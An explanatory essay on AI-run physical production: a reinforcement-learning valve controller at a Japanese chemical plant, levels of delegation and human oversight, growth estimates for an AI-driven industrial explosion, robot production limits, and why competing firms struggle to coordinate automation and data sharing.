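# What could delay handing physical production to highly capable AI: competing firms, scarce systems and political limits

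## What does it mean to let AI run physical production?

Physical production is the making of material things such as metals, fuels, chemicals, machines and buildings. Machines already do most of the heavy physical labor, but people still do much of the work of setting controls, noticing when a process drifts, repairing what breaks and choosing what to build next. Letting AI run production means handing some or all of that work to software.

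The idea draws attention because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. People already operate cranes, drones and control rooms from a distance, so AGI could probably do so too. Some researchers expect that machines would then build more machines and that physical output could double about every year, which they call an industrial explosion. Others expect decades of gradual adoption. The two groups disagree partly about the technology and partly about what would delay its adoption if it worked, from firms that do not coordinate to laws that require a person in charge.

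### Two valves at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese chemical company, makes synthetic rubber from butadiene, which its Yokkaichi plant separates from other hydrocarbons by distillation. The substances have close boiling points, so the separation works well only while the liquid in the column stays at a steady level. At the start of 2022, operators still controlled that level by hand. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, they adjusted two valves about every fifteen minutes to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as they could. Conventional automatic controllers ran much of the process, but the staff had tried and failed to use them for these two valves because changes in the weather kept upsetting the balance.

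Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, proposed letting a program trained by reinforcement learning control the valves. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a score for each result and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. Trial and error on a live chemical plant would be dangerous, so engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the program there. When they could not explain its behaviour, they trained it further. For the next six months it only proposed settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. After that, it moved the valves directly, within fixed limits. The ENEOS manager who presented the project said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The plant's alarms and automatic safety systems stayed on, and operators could switch the program off at any time.

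The program ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover. Plant staff recall in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* that operators phoned during those weeks to ask whether they could stop the program, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. JSR owned the plant at the time. ENEOS bought the business in April 2022, agreed in 2023 to adopt the program formally, and has now used it for more than four years.

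Yokogawa (2023) reported a 40% saving in the steam that operators had previously used to hold the liquid level, not in the whole plant's steam consumption. The companies involved are the source for this figure and nearly everything else reported here about the project, and Yokogawa also sponsored the Control Global article. Still, four years of routine use is harder to exaggerate than a percentage. The joint project began in August 2020, so handing over two valves took about seventeen months, and operators spent six of those months reviewing advice.

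### Four levels of delegation, three forms of oversight

Human oversight is a person's power to understand, approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. At Yokkaichi, operators at first typed in the settings themselves, so they approved each action before it happened. Once the program controlled the valves, they watched it and could stop it. People can also audit a system afterwards by examining its records and products, and change it if something went wrong.

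When people move from approving an AI's actions to watching them to auditing them afterwards, they save time but catch errors later. A shift team can easily approve one valve decision every fifteen minutes, or 96 a day, but nobody can approve each action of a program that adjusts hundreds of valves every few seconds.

AI can take over production to four different degrees, each of which gives up more of this oversight:

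- Advice: the software recommends and the staff act. People keep every form of oversight.
- Supervised control: the software adjusts the process itself while somebody watches. People give up approving each action but can still stop it.
- Unattended operation, or lights-out operation: production runs with nobody on site or at the controls. People give up live watching as well. They audit afterwards, and rely meanwhile on limits and automatic shutdowns that they set beforehand.
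- Self-directed expansion: the software also decides what to build next and orders it built. At the other levels a person still approves every new plant, however little anyone supervises the running of it. Here that approval goes too. People can still audit, but by the time they find a mistake the money has gone and the concrete has set. If software does the auditing as well, no oversight remains.

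Software and people can share control of a single site. At ENEOS, a program controls two valves under supervision, while people run the rest of the business and decide how much rubber to make.

### Where practice stands in 2026

Chemical and oil companies are starting cautiously, with AI that advises operators. Evonik, a German chemical company, uses AI models at Marl and Antwerp that draw on more than a million simulations its engineers ran in advance. The models recommend operating conditions within seconds, and operators review the recommendations before changing anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% on average after Evonik introduced the tool in late 2024. The company's own researchers made this before-and-after comparison, though they published their method in a journal.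 At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, a Honeywell system warns control-room staff of potential problems. It has forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarms, according to BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI*. Five events are too few to show how often such a system would give false warnings.

Supervised control has moved beyond the single column at Yokkaichi. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several programs of the same type now work together to control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. The evaluation is still under way, but Yokogawa (2025) reports early results of 10% to 15% less steam and solvent use and about 5% less electricity use. It also reports that operators intervene much less, which implies that they still do so sometimes. Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, wants to go further and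 have AI run a whole control room. *Borouge advances industry-first AI-powered autonomous operations* (WAM, 2026) gives potential efficiency gains of up to 20%, estimated from a proof of concept.

Most machines that move things are also at this level. Amazon has more than a million mobile robots in its warehouses, and the newer ones find their own way among workers, while earlier models had to stay behind fences. Driverless haul trucks from Caterpillar and Komatsu carry ore at a growing number of mines. People still work at these warehouses and mines, so they don't count as unattended.

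Unattended operation is older than the current wave of AI and mostly does not depend on it. Engineers achieve it by removing variation from a process until a fixed sequence of motions is enough, an approach well suited to machining metal parts. The standard example is FANUC, a Japanese company that uses robots to build robots. Its lines can run unattended for up to 30 days, according to the trade publication Industrial Automation India. The publication also says people remain essential for maintenance, programming and supervision. FANUC itself advertises long periods of continuous operation. No outside inspector has confirmed the 30-day figure, which is a maximum and does not show how long runs usually last.

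Claims about electronics and cars need more caution. When the phone maker Xiaomi opened a plant outside Beijing in 2024, its chief executive said in a video reported by New Atlas that "100% of the key processes are automated", but the company decides which processes are key. Reporters who later toured its production lines were told that Xiaomi's overall automation rate is 81%. Euronews (2026) found about 220 workers there, and Notebookcheck described staff cleaning camera lenses under a microscope. The 81% is also Xiaomi's own figure, but visitors could see the workers for themselves.

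Chang'an's car factory in Chongqing assembles a car every 60 seconds using more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles. Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* that the factory could "theoretically" run without human labour. They also warn that Chinese firms have a reason to exaggerate how many robots they buy, because subsidies depend on those purchases. Naked Capitalism's *The Economist Wrecks Its Limited Credibility in Article on Dark Factories* (2026) attacks The Economist for ignoring China's progress, but concedes that no car factory there is fully dark yet, because a couple of operations still use people.

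According to the Economist article quoted in the post, General Motors planned a lights-out factory in Saginaw, Michigan, in the 1980s, but the robots could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers, and the company eventually closed it. The article also reports that the world had about 177 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2024. South Korea, which had the most robots per worker, had 1,220 by Grant-Chapman and colleagues' count, or roughly one robot for every eight workers. Roland Berger's *Building autonomous factories to solve the labor scarcity challenge* (2026) still describes the lights-out factory as an aspiration for most manufacturers, even though the consultancy has good reason to promote automation.

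There is no documented case of self-directed expansion. The programs at Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Marl could not attempt it. Engineers prepared each one for a single process, so they are far more specialized than a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general AI systems at a given date. Predictions of very fast growth assume something closer to a frontier model with an engineer's range, able to take on an unfamiliar plant without long preparation, such as seventeen months for two valves.

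*Toward deep automation*, an essay on AI and manufacturing, argues that such a system would not need large numbers of humanoid robots. A factory making a product that requires 1,000 separate motions could use general-purpose robots, or a chain of 1,000 simple devices that make one motion each. If a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain yields a thousand times the output for the same money. These numbers are only illustrative, and the main expense would be designing so many specialised machines. If AI took over the design, and the programming of the machine tools that cut the parts, much of the work of creating a new factory would become software work, and ordering the factory would be a small further step.

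Estimates of how far off this is vary widely. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate a stricter condition, in which AI systems have their own mines, factories and robots and could keep growing if every human died. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. They disagree less about a weaker version, in which AI makes all the high-level decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the manual work. Lee thinks that could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He doubts that people would put up with it, a question that advances in robotics would not settle.

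### Postponing, slowing and capping

A limit on automated production can delay growth, slow it or cap it. People who argue about "bottlenecks" often fail to distinguish these effects, although their consequences differ greatly. Suppose, for illustration, that without any limit output would double every year from today. After *t* years, output is 2^((*t* − *s*)/*d*) times its present level, where *s* is the delay before growth starts and *d* is the doubling time. With no limit, *s* is zero and *d* is one year.

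| Limit | Output after ten years (today = 1) | Years to reach 1,024 times today's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 10 |
| Start three years late | 128 | 13 |
| Doubling time of two years instead of one | 32 | 20 |
| Ceiling at ten times today's output | 10 | Never |

The postponed economy stays three years behind the unlimited one. The slowed economy falls further behind every year. The capped economy grows as fast as the unlimited one for a little over three years and then stops growing, however good its machines are.

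A requirement for human review can delay a handover once, slow growth or cap output, depending on how often it applies. At Yokkaichi, operators reviewed the program's advice for six months, which delayed a single handover. If every new generation of plants had to pass six months of review before it could help build the next, a doubling time of one year would become eighteen months. Requiring a qualified person to approve each action could cap output, because the number of qualified people is limited and each can approve only so much in a day. The cap would then rise only as fast as more people could be trained.

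Three kinds of limits could matter. The first is coordination between firms, since mines, toolmakers and chip factories would have to expand together, and competing companies have no common plan. The second is the supply of AI systems. The best may be scarce, either because there is too little computing power to run them or because their owners and governments restrict who may use them. The third is political and economic, and includes legal duties to keep a person in charge, opposition from unions such as the one contesting Atlas humanoid robots at Hyundai, refusals of land, power and permits, cost, and rivalry between states. Rivalry also weakens the other limits, because when one firm or country holds back, its competitors may go ahead.

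## How fast could automated production grow without these limits?

Physical output now takes decades to double. Researchers have estimated how fast it could grow if AI and robots did all the work and no political or commercial obstacle stood in the way, and two of their estimates give a doubling time of about a year. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar based their 2025 estimate on wages and the value of factories. In 2026, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed calculation from government records of what nearly 400 American industries buy and own.

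### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

The term "industrial explosion" comes from Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Davidson and Hadshar describe as a rough research note. They expect AI to master office work before many capable robots exist, so at first people would still do the physical work while AI watched through cameras and told each worker what to do. Later, robots would replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Nanotechnology would come last, with very small machines building things faster than large ones can.

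Davidson and Hadshar estimate that output would rise about tenfold in the period when AI directs human labour. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker, and the best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI could also take up manual work, perhaps doubling the manual workforce. Multiplying 2 × 3 × 2 gives 12, which they round to "about 10X". This figure is probably too high. Top firms are productive partly because they have good workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some of the same advantage twice. Making ten times as many goods would also require much more steel and electricity, which firms could not get just by giving workers better instructions.

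Once robots do the work, growth can be measured by how long they take to double their population. One of Davidson and Hadshar's two methods for estimating this compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it would need about two years to produce output worth as much as that capital. (They print both figures in billions, which must be a slip, because Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) puts all private equipment and structures in the country at about $27 trillion. The ratio is the same either way.) They then assume that with AI directing the work, the equipment would be two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to a year or less. Half of the speed in their answer therefore comes from this assumption rather than from factory data.

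The other method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. A robot that works day and night and matches the best workers might do $240,000 worth of labour a year. If it costs $100,000, it would earn back its price in five months. But that price covers only the rent of the factory that made it. Doubling the robot population would require building new factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on engineers and managers reduce it to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar trust this method less, and at one point in their appendix they conclude that the first doublings would take "a few years, rather than months or decades", so "about a year" is the middle of a wide range.

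They expect growth to speed up after that. In other industries, costs have typically halved after production doubled a few times. If robots follow the same pattern, their number would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. They use animal populations as an upper limit, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The expected speed-up depends on technology continuing to improve. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* quotes the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity is falling sharply, so that each further improvement takes more research than the last. The foundation comments that this would seem to undercut forecasts of explosive growth driven by research. The finding does not affect Binder's calculation, because he assumes no new technology beyond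 what it takes to replace workers.

### How Binder calculates the maximum rate

Binder asks how fast an economy could grow if machines took over every job and kept making things exactly as Americans did in 2017. 2017 is the latest year for which the US government has published a detailed input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. He proceeds in four steps.

1. From the table he reads how many dollars of each good an industry uses up for every dollar of output, such as the steel that goes into a dollar's worth of cars. He does this for 398 industries.
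2. From separate records of equipment and buildings he works out how much capital each industry must own to produce a dollar of output a year. To the $27 trillion in private hands he adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities.
3. He subtracts what wears out. Equipment typically loses 10% to 20% of its value a year and structures 2% to 4%.
4. He assumes that everything left over becomes new capital, then looks for the mix of industries that can all grow together at the highest steady rate. This is the Von Neumann growth rate.

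In symbols, *x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*. Here *x* lists the output of every industry, *g* is the growth rate, and *A*, *D* and *B* give the supplies used up, the worn-out capital replaced and the capital needed per unit of output. Suppose an economy makes a single product, and each dollar of yearly output uses up 45 cents of supplies, wears out 7 cents of equipment and requires 80 cents of plant. That leaves 48 cents to enlarge the plant, which allows a growth rate of 48/80, or 0.6 a year. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, or a little under 1.2 years.

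When the economy is divided into 398 industries, growth also depends on their mix. In the fastest-growing mix, construction rises from about 5% of output to 20% and machinery from 1% to 17%, while most consumer goods and services disappear. Assuming that labour is free and plants keep their present hours, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.61 a year, which doubles output every 1.1 years.

That seems absurdly fast compared with an ordinary economy, which uses much the same machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) attributes most of the difference to how people use their output. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces things that have worn out. They have little reason to build many more factories, since nobody would be free to staff them. If the workers were also made in factories, a lack of staff would no longer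 be a reason not to build.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with coarser data. He set aside Britain and Ireland, whose figures look unreliable, and the remaining rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The United States was at 0.54, so the result is not specific to that country. He left out China, the largest manufacturer, because he could not find reliable data.

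### What robots, mines, building time and consumption take away

Binder expects robots and computers to be cheap compared with the people they replace. He estimates that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost $30,000, because it contains much the same parts as a car. Labour at $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours in a year is worth $262,800, so a robot that never stopped and worked as fast as a person would pay for itself in about six weeks. A robot that worked at half the speed for half the hours would take about 24 weeks.

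A short payback time doesn't mean production can double that quickly because, as Davidson and Hadshar point out, more robots need more factories, and the factories need more steel, machine tools and power. The short payback does explain why robots and data centres together make up only about 2% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, where most of the investment goes into buildings, machinery and metal.

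The table below adds the costs one at a time, so each row includes those above it. Emergency utilisation means that plants run around the clock, as in wartime, with realistic pauses for maintenance. The growth rates are Binder's, and the brackets give the doubling time in years.

| What the calculation includes | Current utilisation | Emergency utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1) | 0.85 (0.8) |
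| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 (1.2) | 0.79 (0.9) |
| Double the capital for mining, oil and gas | 0.51 (1.4) | 0.70 (1.0) |
| Time to build and deliver | 0.45 (1.5) | 0.59 (1.2) |
| Part of output consumed | 0.23 (3.0) | 0.32 (2.2) |

Binder usually summarizes his results with the figures in the right-hand column, which is reasonable because robots don't need sleep. He thinks an automated economy could do better still, since robots would also shorten the pauses in production. Running a plant every hour of the year would bring the rate after construction lags to 0.95. But these results depend heavily on round-the-clock running. With today's hours and some consumption, the doubling time is three years.

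Some costs could also be larger than the table allows. Binder's figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* show that a tenfold rise in the price of robots and chips would cut the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46, lengthening the doubling time from under eleven months to a year and a half. In a later article, however, he claims that such a rise would not significantly affect growth. The price of computing is less certain than that of robots, because he relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. Replying to readers as djbinder, he conceded that AI needing a thousand times as much computing could be "a strong drag", though he expects costs to fall fast enough that it would not last.

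Minerals matter little. Iron is plentiful, and although copper ores are getting poorer, aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Energy is the harder problem. The world has already extracted about half of its recoverable oil, and the rest could not supply an economy several times larger. Coal could, but burning that much would do ruinous damage to the climate. In Binder's model of an economy run entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at prices projected for 2030, the rate drops from 0.79 to 0.45. With nuclear power it drops to 0.50. Both are well below the 0.70 in the table, even before any construction lag, so 0.59 looks high for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that a reliable supply would need far more than four hours of storage, which would lower the solar figure further.

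The faster an economy grows, the more output it loses to construction time. Steel in an unfinished factory produces nothing, and in an economy that doubles every ten months, a two-year wait means missing more than one doubling. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Because builders add materials gradually, the average wait is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. Most factories today take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

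Consumption takes the largest share. Binder models it with a standard economic formula in which people weigh goods now against more goods later, and this cuts the growth rate from 0.59 to 0.32. He treats the result as an illustration, because nobody knows how much people would save in such an economy. Competition between firms or states might push them to reinvest nearly everything.

### Getting there from today's economy

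All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few foundries. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift, using 71 broader industries and keeping consumption from falling below its present level. In his model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them relative to what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the important industries, because they are already large and need a lot of capital per unit of output.

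Since everything else needs energy, he treats the first doubling of utilities as the best sign that the whole economy has doubled. That doubling takes 2.4 years with plants running around the clock and no construction lag, or 4.3 years at today's operating hours. It also takes 4.3 years with plants running around the clock, a half-year lag and half of output saved, and the next doubling takes another 2.3. A one-year lag and a savings rate of 30% push the first doubling to nearly seven years. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, since people are using most of them and houses are poorly suited to use as factories.

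These figures count against Davidson and Hadshar's first stage. A forum version of their note, also called *The Industrial Explosion*, suggests that AI-directed workers could raise physical output tenfold "within a few years". In Binder's model, utilities take almost five years to grow eightfold, even with full automation from the first day and no construction lag. Raising output tenfold in less time would require far less energy per product.

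Increasing investment speeds up growth less than one might expect. In a simplified version of the model, if investors put 13% of national income into a self-reproducing robot sector, roughly what the United States now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it doubles in about twelve. Cutting investment more than a hundredfold therefore delays the doubling by only about seven years, because the sector soon grows mostly from its own output.

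Robot production would start from a small base. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, but they distrust the trend because most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Makers of industrial robot arms produced about 570,000, and their output doubles only about every eight years.

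Denain and Rivière suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that money is no obstacle. New robot factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The entire current output of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that more than 15 million would need unusual luck.

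One wartime precedent is American fighter production, which was growing by a quarter each year before the Second World War and nearly tripled each year during it. Synthetic rubber, by contrast, took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, with the government paying.

In Binder's model, more than 20 million robots exist about four years after automation begins. He takes the similarity to Epoch AI's figures as a check on his own, but the check is loose because he counts all existing robots and Epoch AI counts a year's production. Still, Denain and Rivière also find production reaching millions of robots a year within about three years, even though they assume ordinary human managers and no robots building robots.

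### Late starts and slower growth

If output would otherwise double every year, starting two years late cuts it to a quarter of what it would have been at any later date. If growth starts on time but output doubles only every two years, output is a quarter of what it would have been after four years and 1/32 after ten.

Binder's own rates lead to the same conclusion. Growing at a rate of 0.32 instead of 0.59 for ten years leaves output about 15 times lower, while a two-year delay at 0.59 leaves it only about three times lower. The share of output a society consumes could therefore matter more than whether it starts in 2030 or 2032. A late start matters more for rivals, since Binder points out that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production, and so potentially four times the weapons.

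In reply to sceptics, Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. Given the arithmetic above, that is fair if firms hesitate only once, but not if they hesitate again over every new generation of factories.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The largest assumption is full automation, which Binder states openly. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation will not happen. Even if people still had to do one task in twenty, he estimates that output could grow twentyfold before a shortage of workers limited it, because everyone freed from the other tasks could help with the remaining ones.

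Binder's estimate is probably too low because it assumes production methods stay as they were in 2017. Factories have aisles, lighting and slow production lines because people work in them, and the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how much faster growth could be without such things, using only technology that already exists or once did. But the method can also miss a shortage of one specialized component, because an input-output table groups many products into each industry. Readers of an earlier version, *AI Industrial Takeoff*, suggested computer chips as an example. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs and that building more chip factories can offset a long wait for chips. He also admitted that he had not investigated the question in detail.

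The forum user who cross-posted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because Binder calculated a maximum growth rate, which is a poor guide to how fast an economy will actually grow. His calculation does rule out the claim that machinery physically cannot reproduce itself fast enough for such an explosion.

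People disagree more about whether machines could do all the work, and much of the dispute concerns hands. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity and that today's humanoids will not learn it. The skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, and current training methods leave out what they sense.

Binder agrees that human hands are better than robotic ones but thinks this hardly matters. By his classification, only about a third of the tasks in an economy built for growth need movement and manual skill. Half of that manual work takes place in factories, where engineers can redesign the job so that a machine holds the tool directly. He also argues that a sufficiently intelligent system could do a lot with crude grippers, since amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers on a cable and almost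 no sense of touch.

The amputee comparison is good evidence that a worker can do without fingertips, but weaker evidence about robots, because the person wearing the hook still has a human body to brace and balance with. Demonstrations of remotely operated robots are also inconclusive, since they show humanoids folding laundry and loading dishwashers slowly, and almost never using power tools or digging. Binder is least sure about flexible cables and about work done by feel in places nobody can see, such as fastening a connector behind a panel. He guesses that there are a few percent of tasks that machines today could not do. Many of those are repairs to equipment that engineers designed for human hands, so Brooks's objection applies most strongly to existing plants. New plants could avoid much of the problem if their designers planned for machines from the start.

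Better hands would also be harder to make in large numbers. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's current Optimus design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and that if much of the industry followed, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. Production could grow fastest for robots with simple grippers.

To find the fastest path from today's economy, Binder's model also assumes that a single planner controls investment in all 71 industries. The planner knows years ahead how much metal, machinery and power each industry will need, and has it all produced in the right order. In a market economy, separate firms make those decisions, usually without knowing what the others will build.

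## Why is it hard for competing firms to automate together?

A car contains parts from hundreds of companies, and the carmaker usually knows little about how they run their plants. An AI with access to data from all of those plants might slow a stamping line on Monday because a paint supplier will run short on Thursday, or change a bracket so that three firms' machines could handle it more easily. It would do part of the planner's job in Binder's model. But each firm would probably let such a system into its own plants and keep its data from everyone else, so the AI would optimise each company separately.

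How much would be lost if firms didn't cooperate depends on where the gains from AI are. A company can achieve some of them alone. *Toward deep automation* cites a Chinese company that told the BBC it had used AI in its engineering to make a chess-playing robot for about $1,000, when the arm alone could have pushed the price to around $40,000. But according to the essay, much of the benefit will probably come from designing products, machines and production processes together, and different companies usually do those jobs.

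### Secrets and stranded machines

Process temperatures, scrap rates, costs and spare capacity are often trade secrets, and a shared planner would need most of them. A rival could copy a good recipe, and a customer such as a carmaker could use a supplier's true costs to work out how low a price to demand. Software can reduce the risk by keeping the data on each firm's own computers and sharing only answers, such as whether a plant can deliver 500 more parts by Tuesday. This protects recipes fairly well but spare capacity poorly, because the answers reveal it.

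Even firms that trust each other with data may not want to invest together. Suppose a supplier spends $10 million on an automated line that fits only one carmaker's products and planning system, expecting to earn $12 million from it. The line is worth perhaps $2 million to anyone else. Once it is built, the carmaker can insist on new terms that leave the supplier with $3 million, and the supplier will accept because it would get less elsewhere. A supplier that sees this coming won't build the line. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

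A firm that invests in equipment suited to one partner risks hold-up, in which the partner uses that dependence to demand better terms. Oliver Williamson built much of his work on this problem, and Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian set it out in a 1978 article on vertical integration, the ownership of several stages of production by one firm. A contract can help, but nobody can foresee every change in technology or demand over the life of a factory. All four economists therefore predicted that firms will merge when their equipment is of little use to anyone else. The 1978 article's best-known example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors and came under its full ownership in 1926. Klein, Crawford and Alchian thought Fisher had exploited its long contract, partly by refusing to put its plants next to its customer's. Ronald Coase later reexamined the historical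 record and concluded that no such hold-up had taken place. His objection doesn't refute the general theory, but the dispute is a reason not to assume that firms which could exploit each other usually do.

AI could make hold-up better or worse, depending on the kind of automation. A general-purpose robot can work for another customer next month, so its owner is hard to exploit. The chain of 1,000 simple devices described earlier would be much cheaper per part, but it makes only one product and has little value if the buyer leaves. A supplier building for a single customer therefore takes the greatest risk when it chooses the most efficient form of automation.

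### A bet on everyone else

Some investments are profitable only if other firms invest too. *Industrialization and the Big Push* (1989), by Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, models this problem to explain why poor countries sometimes fail to industrialise even when everyone would profit from it. In one of its examples, a railway covers its costs only if enough factories open to use it, and the factories are profitable only if somebody builds the railway. Robot makers and their suppliers depend on each other in a similar way. A gearbox maker won't build a plant to supply five million robots a year until it expects enough orders, and robot makers can't place those orders until they're confident the gearboxes will be available.

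A simple game shows why each firm needs confidence that the others will join. Every firm in a supply chain must pay 10 to connect to a shared planner, and each gains 30 only if all of them connect. If they all do, each firm is 20 better off and would lose that gain by pulling out. If none do, a firm that connected alone would lose 10. Both outcomes are stable because no firm can do better by changing only its own decision.

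A firm that pays 10 to join and gets back 30 only if all the others join should do so if it thinks the chance of that is at least one in three. If the chain has *n* firms and each of the others joins independently with probability *p*, the condition is *p*^(*n* − 1) ≥ 1/3. With three firms, each must think each of the others is at least 58% likely to join. With ten firms, that rises to 89%. If a firm thought each of the other nine was only 80% likely to join, the chance of all nine joining would be about 13%, well below the one in three it needs.

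The table shows what happens when somebody else, such as a government, pays part of the cost.

| Firms in the chain | Firm pays all 10 | Firm pays 5 | Firm pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 41% | 18% |
| 10 | 89% | 82% | 69% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% | 97% |

Subsidies work well for short chains and poorly for long ones. Firms could instead sign a contract that takes effect only once all of them have signed, so that none risks paying for nothing. But the last firm can then refuse to sign unless the others give it a share of their gains. In a chain of ten, the other nine stand to gain 180 between them.

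A powerful customer can more easily get firms to join. If a carmaker refuses to buy from suppliers that stay out, and losing its business would cost each of them more than 10, each does better by joining whatever the others do. Coordination is also easier in practice than in the game, because real firms watch one another and follow the same large customers, so their decisions aren't independent. A network with a few members missing also usually still has some value.

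### Incompatible data and competition law

Connecting plants is also tedious. Two machines may record the same temperature under different names, in different units and at different intervals, and many factories run on old software that wasn't designed to share data. MHP's *Industry 4.0 Barometer 2026* (2026), a consultancy's survey, finds that old systems and poor networks are slowing the adoption of new digital tools in Britain and the German-speaking countries. MHP sells help with such problems, but few engineers would dispute that they exist. Highly capable AI should weaken this obstacle sooner than the others, because translating between data formats is office work, though it can't settle who should be allowed to see the data.

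Competition law is part of the difficulty. In the European Union and the United States, rivals that tell each other their planned prices or output risk heavy penalties, because the exchange can keep prices high even without an explicit agreement. A supplier and its customer are allowed to share much more, but large suppliers serve several competing carmakers, so a planner for the whole supply chain would hold the production plans of all those carmakers.

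Competing firms can still run into competition law when they share data through software rather than directly. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommended rents to landlords using confidential data from their competitors. The settlement proposed in 2025 would restrict RealPage's use of recent confidential data, which a production planner also needs. Competition law can still allow a planner that gives each firm only its own schedule, and authorities can approve cooperation that benefits customers. The law is therefore more likely to limit a shared system and delay it for legal review than to forbid it.

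### Five years of sharing data in the car industry

The European car industry has been trying to overcome these obstacles since the spring of 2021, when 28 companies founded Catena-X, a network for exchanging data without handing it all to one intermediary. Porsche's *The Supply Chain — Reimagined* says that the German economics ministry contributed about €110 million to its early software and that the association had 170 members in 2023. The network now has over 1,000 companies, according to Catena-X's *Eclipse Tractus-X Community Days Are Back for Their 7th Edition*. This growth is fast but slower than Catena-X wanted. Automotive World's *Catena-X* reports that it once aimed to attract more than 1,000 new suppliers in a single year.

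The number of connected companies is a poor measure of how much data they exchange or what they do with it. Many of the uses that Catena-X promotes are record-keeping, such as certificates, carbon footprints, and the battery passports that the EU will require from 18 February 2027. Its demand and capacity management tool comes closest to a shared planner, letting customers and suppliers compare expected orders with what the plants can make. Catena-X says this use is still becoming established.

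The network's growth resembles the game. Large companies joined first, and eight of the world's ten biggest car suppliers now use it, according to Catena-X's *Cyber Threats and Market Volatility Signal New Reality for Global Automotive Industry* (2026). Major European carmakers increasingly require membership in their supplier contracts, which is the powerful customer's solution. Smaller firms can also get a subsidy. Catena-X and IDSA's *23-Millionen-€ Data Space Accelerator gestartet* (2026) announces a government-funded programme that pays a company up to €15,000 for connecting and exchanging certificates, and up to €15,000 more for a second use. The €23 million budget would cover fewer than 800 firms at the full rate. The organisers say that many small suppliers lack the resources to take part or don't know what the network could do for them, and that its main benefits won't appear unless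 these suppliers join.

Catena-X also claims that a company can connect within two weeks and see savings in its first month. If that were typical, firms would hardly need contracts and subsidies to persuade them to join. The trade publisher ap Verlag, more cautious in *Daten teilen, Wertschöpfung steigern*, recommends that mid-sized firms start with one limited pilot and measure the results, because common standards don't clean up a company's own data. It also warns that a joint publication by McKinsey and Fraunhofer does not prove that firms that share data grow faster.

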